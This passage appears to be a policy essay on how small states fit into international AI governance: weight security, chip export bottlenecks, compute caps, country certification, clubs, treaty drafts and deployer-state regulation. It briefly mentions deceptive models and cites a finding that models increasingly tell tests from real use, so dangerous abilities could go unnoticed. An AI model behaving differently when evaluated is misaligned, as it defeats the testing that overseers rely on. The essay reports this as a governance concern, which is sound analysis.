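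Model weights can be stolen from anywhere a copy is stored. Writing in 2024, Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. When a developer puts a copy of its model in a small state's data centre to serve nearby customers faster, local police and building guards have to help protect weights whose security matters to the whole world.

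Progress in safety research depends mostly on the best single contribution. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect a deceptive model, every country can use it, and a hold-out that contributes nothing does no damage. A small state can still make the best contribution on a neglected subject, as Singapore tried to do with safety tests in languages other than English.

### Chips that a hold-out must import

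A small state that wanted to train a leading model against the wishes of the larger powers would first have to get the chips. Belfield notes that each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks would hold back a small state only as long as China did not supply it.

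Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. A run of that size would take two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many operations, which would take the same chips eight years, so governments don't need to worry much about a hold-out with a single rack of machines.

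This protection weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. If the trend continued long enough, home computers could train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Work on verification has concentrated on specialised AI chips, which are easier to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI agreements, covers these chips but not consumer graphics cards.

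The same 16 H100s can already run many large open-weight models, and Scher and colleagues would leave them unmonitored because they fall just within the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already published. A chip embargo can therefore keep a small hold-out from developing a leading model, but not from hosting one that somebody else has released or stolen.

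### Certifying countries and tying the certificate to trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could also refuse to sell them chips.

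Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines but cannot ground a plane. The United States and other countries with large markets use ICAO's standards when they decide whose airlines may land. Any country that wants its airline to fly to New York therefore has a reason to pay for competent inspectors.

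Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to enforce them would lose its own certificate. Normally, each government waits for others to punish a violator, because punishment costs the country that imposes it. If one very large market left, though, others might follow. Linking AI rules to trade is still a sound idea. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

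For a small state without AI developers, most of the licensing law would apply to nobody at first. The hard part would be proving that it could enforce the law if a developer arrived. Trager and colleagues propose that such a state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own courts imposed the penalties. In return, it would keep its access to markets and chips and get technical help. Countries have given similar help in aviation. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore provided courses.

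It is less clear what an uncertified small state would lose. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would ban AI products whose supply chain includes any uncertified country. If Mauritius were uncertified, this would hit a Mauritian firm that adapts an American model for customers abroad. In another, they would require only that the AI was trained in a certified country, so the same firm could keep exporting. The narrower version is better because it puts pressure on places that train models and leaves ordinary software exporters alone. Either version would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot see which model a company used to write its code.

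Belfield avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on chips, which are physical goods. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Rwanda could ignore the agreement until it wanted a large data centre. But Belfield says his plans would make much less sense if training stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power.

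### Clubs and shared certificates

A smaller group of governments can start without waiting for the rest. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), a mathematical model of cooperation on AI norms, suggests that small groups and voluntary membership may make cooperation easier to sustain. Trager and colleagues add that friendly states share secrets more readily and can act faster, but that outsiders have less reason to respect rules they did not help write.

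Clubs differ in whom they admit. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and instruments. Several Western-led ones, such as the Council of Europe's convention, expect members to share commitments to human rights and democracy. China's WAICO, still only a proposal in June 2026, would admit any sovereign state without such a test. It got the top score for attention to the development gap, which none of the eight Western-led entries did. However, it scored only one out of five for organisational machinery, because nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

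A small state that joins a Western-led club accepts legal commitments or testing methods in return for shared information and a say in later rules. If it joined China's organisation, it would get a promise of access to technology and have to do little more than sign. Neither arrangement does much about hold-outs, because demanding standards leave out the states most likely to ignore them, and those states can join a club with almost no requirements without changing what they do.

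Mutual recognition requires less of governments than a club does. UNU's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, wants countries to accept each other's certificates for AI systems that meet a trusted international standard. He also wants developers to be allowed to sell a model only if they keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored it. A state with few engineers could write an ISO standard into its law and accept certificates from abroad, and its own exporters would then need only one test.

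The risk of mutual recognition is that if one member certifies a product carelessly, every member admits it. Other European regulators feared this when Malta licensed crypto companies. Even a careful test may mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Governments should therefore recognise certificates only for products they can withdraw later, and keep the power to retest them.

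### Treaty drafts with terms for outsiders

Early treaty drafts relied on states to report their own hardware. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), governments would declare large concentrations of advanced chips and agree on a way for independent evaluators to investigate.

Scher and colleagues ask for much more. Each member would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities declared to an international technical body. It would also have to update its list of chips every 90 days, announce any transfer 14 days ahead, admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours and ban some AI research. Armenia's new data centre, with 6,144 chips, is more than 380 times the limit, and many university clusters would exceed it too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that treaty inspectors and domestic regulators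 need substantially different things from hardware controls, so a small state might have to pay for both kinds.

In return, members could keep running existing AI models and buying chips. The draft presumes approval of chip sales between members and refusal of sales to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off both these rentals and outsiders' access to AI models over the internet. For a country that uses AI mainly through foreign companies, losing access to the models would hurt far more than the chip ban.

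The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or seize any state's chips, or destroy them by military action, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. A treaty cannot normally create duties for states that never agreed to it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers reject using that right against a threat that has not yet materialised.

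Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They model much of it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Israel is thought to have built its first bomb in the 1960s, when it had fewer than three million people, which suggests that a small hold-out can matter a great deal if it has the scientists and a friendly supplier.

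### Regulating together where people use AI

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* for starting with "deployer states", whose businesses use and adapt models that others develop. A lender or hospital has premises and staff in the country, so the regulator can fine it without help from abroad. Companies that follow the rules also have a reason to report rivals that don't, and they want safer models from their suppliers because they share the blame when something goes wrong.

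Hacker and colleagues' argument depends on AI having many competing users. That condition fits Brazil better than a small state, where two banks may hold most of the loans and the government may be the largest user of AI. But a small state's regulator has only a few companies to watch, and it can already threaten to revoke a bank's licence.

Several small states could strengthen this power by adopting the same condition. Suppose ten governments let banks and hospitals use a model only if its developer published a specified set of test results. The developer would prepare the results once for ten markets, and users in each country would have a reason to ask for them. A neighbour that stayed out would mainly leave its own patients and borrowers less protected, so the group could start without it. Hacker and colleagues also want deployer states to vote together in international standards bodies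 such as ISO.

Rules at the point of use cannot replace rules for developers. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in their 20 jurisdictions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators usually act only after harm occurs. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people can use a capable model to produce them wherever it is available. Criminals who run a stolen model will also ignore rules on its use. Joint regulation by deployer states is therefore most useful for everyday consumer harms and least useful for the risks that make hold-outs dangerous.

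### What coordination costs

Common rules limit arbitrage, but they require governments to give up some sovereignty and room to experiment, and negotiating them may take years while the technology changes.

Common rules leave countries less room to experiment, which matters most where nobody knows which rule works. Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive evidence can expose people to serious harm, but that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. If governments had agreed on one testing method in 2023, they would have fixed it before AI agents were common and before models became good at recognising tests. Different national rules on chatbots or credit scoring let countries learn from each other, and most of the harm from a bad choice falls on the country that made it. But one country's lax security for a dangerous model could harm everyone. Governments therefore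 have a much stronger reason to agree on a few common rules for training and protecting the most capable models than to harmonise the rest of AI law.

Full membership would not guarantee safety either. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the Beijing-based World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Many governments that might police hold-outs do not yet have such arrangements themselves.

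### Would small states be policed under other people's rules?

Small states have good reason to suspect that a global AI agreement would treat them unequally. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Trager and colleagues want seats for states without leading AI companies, but they also discuss weighted votes and reserved seats to keep powerful states involved. Their design would treat companies unequally too. The leading laboratories would be inspected by their home governments, to protect trade secrets, while small states would be the most likely to hand their companies over to international inspectors.

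Financial regulation shows what outside pressure on small states can be like. Mauritius and the Cayman Islands have no seats on the Financial Action Task Force and take part only through regional bodies, yet its grey list made business harder for both. The reforms needed to get off the list were a burden, but both governments knew what the task force wanted. Singapore, by contrast, has to negotiate with Washington over its place on the November list of chip risks, and a country with less to offer might not get a meeting.

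A certificate with published criteria could therefore give a small state some leverage, since a supplier would have to explain why it still refused to sell. But Trager and colleagues make certification necessary, not sufficient, for chip exports. A small state could pass the law, admit the auditors, restrict its own trade and still get no chips. Scher and colleagues promise more on chips, but only the United States and China are sure of seats on their council.

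Technical help is the more dependable benefit, because Kyrgyzstan received it and most small regulators lack engineers. It does not determine who writes the rules. Before joining, small states could reasonably ask for elected seats, a right of appeal and a presumption that certified members may buy chips. Armenia could bargain for these terms on its own because other states would want the agreement to cover its data centre. Mauritius has no such asset and would do better to negotiate as part of a group.
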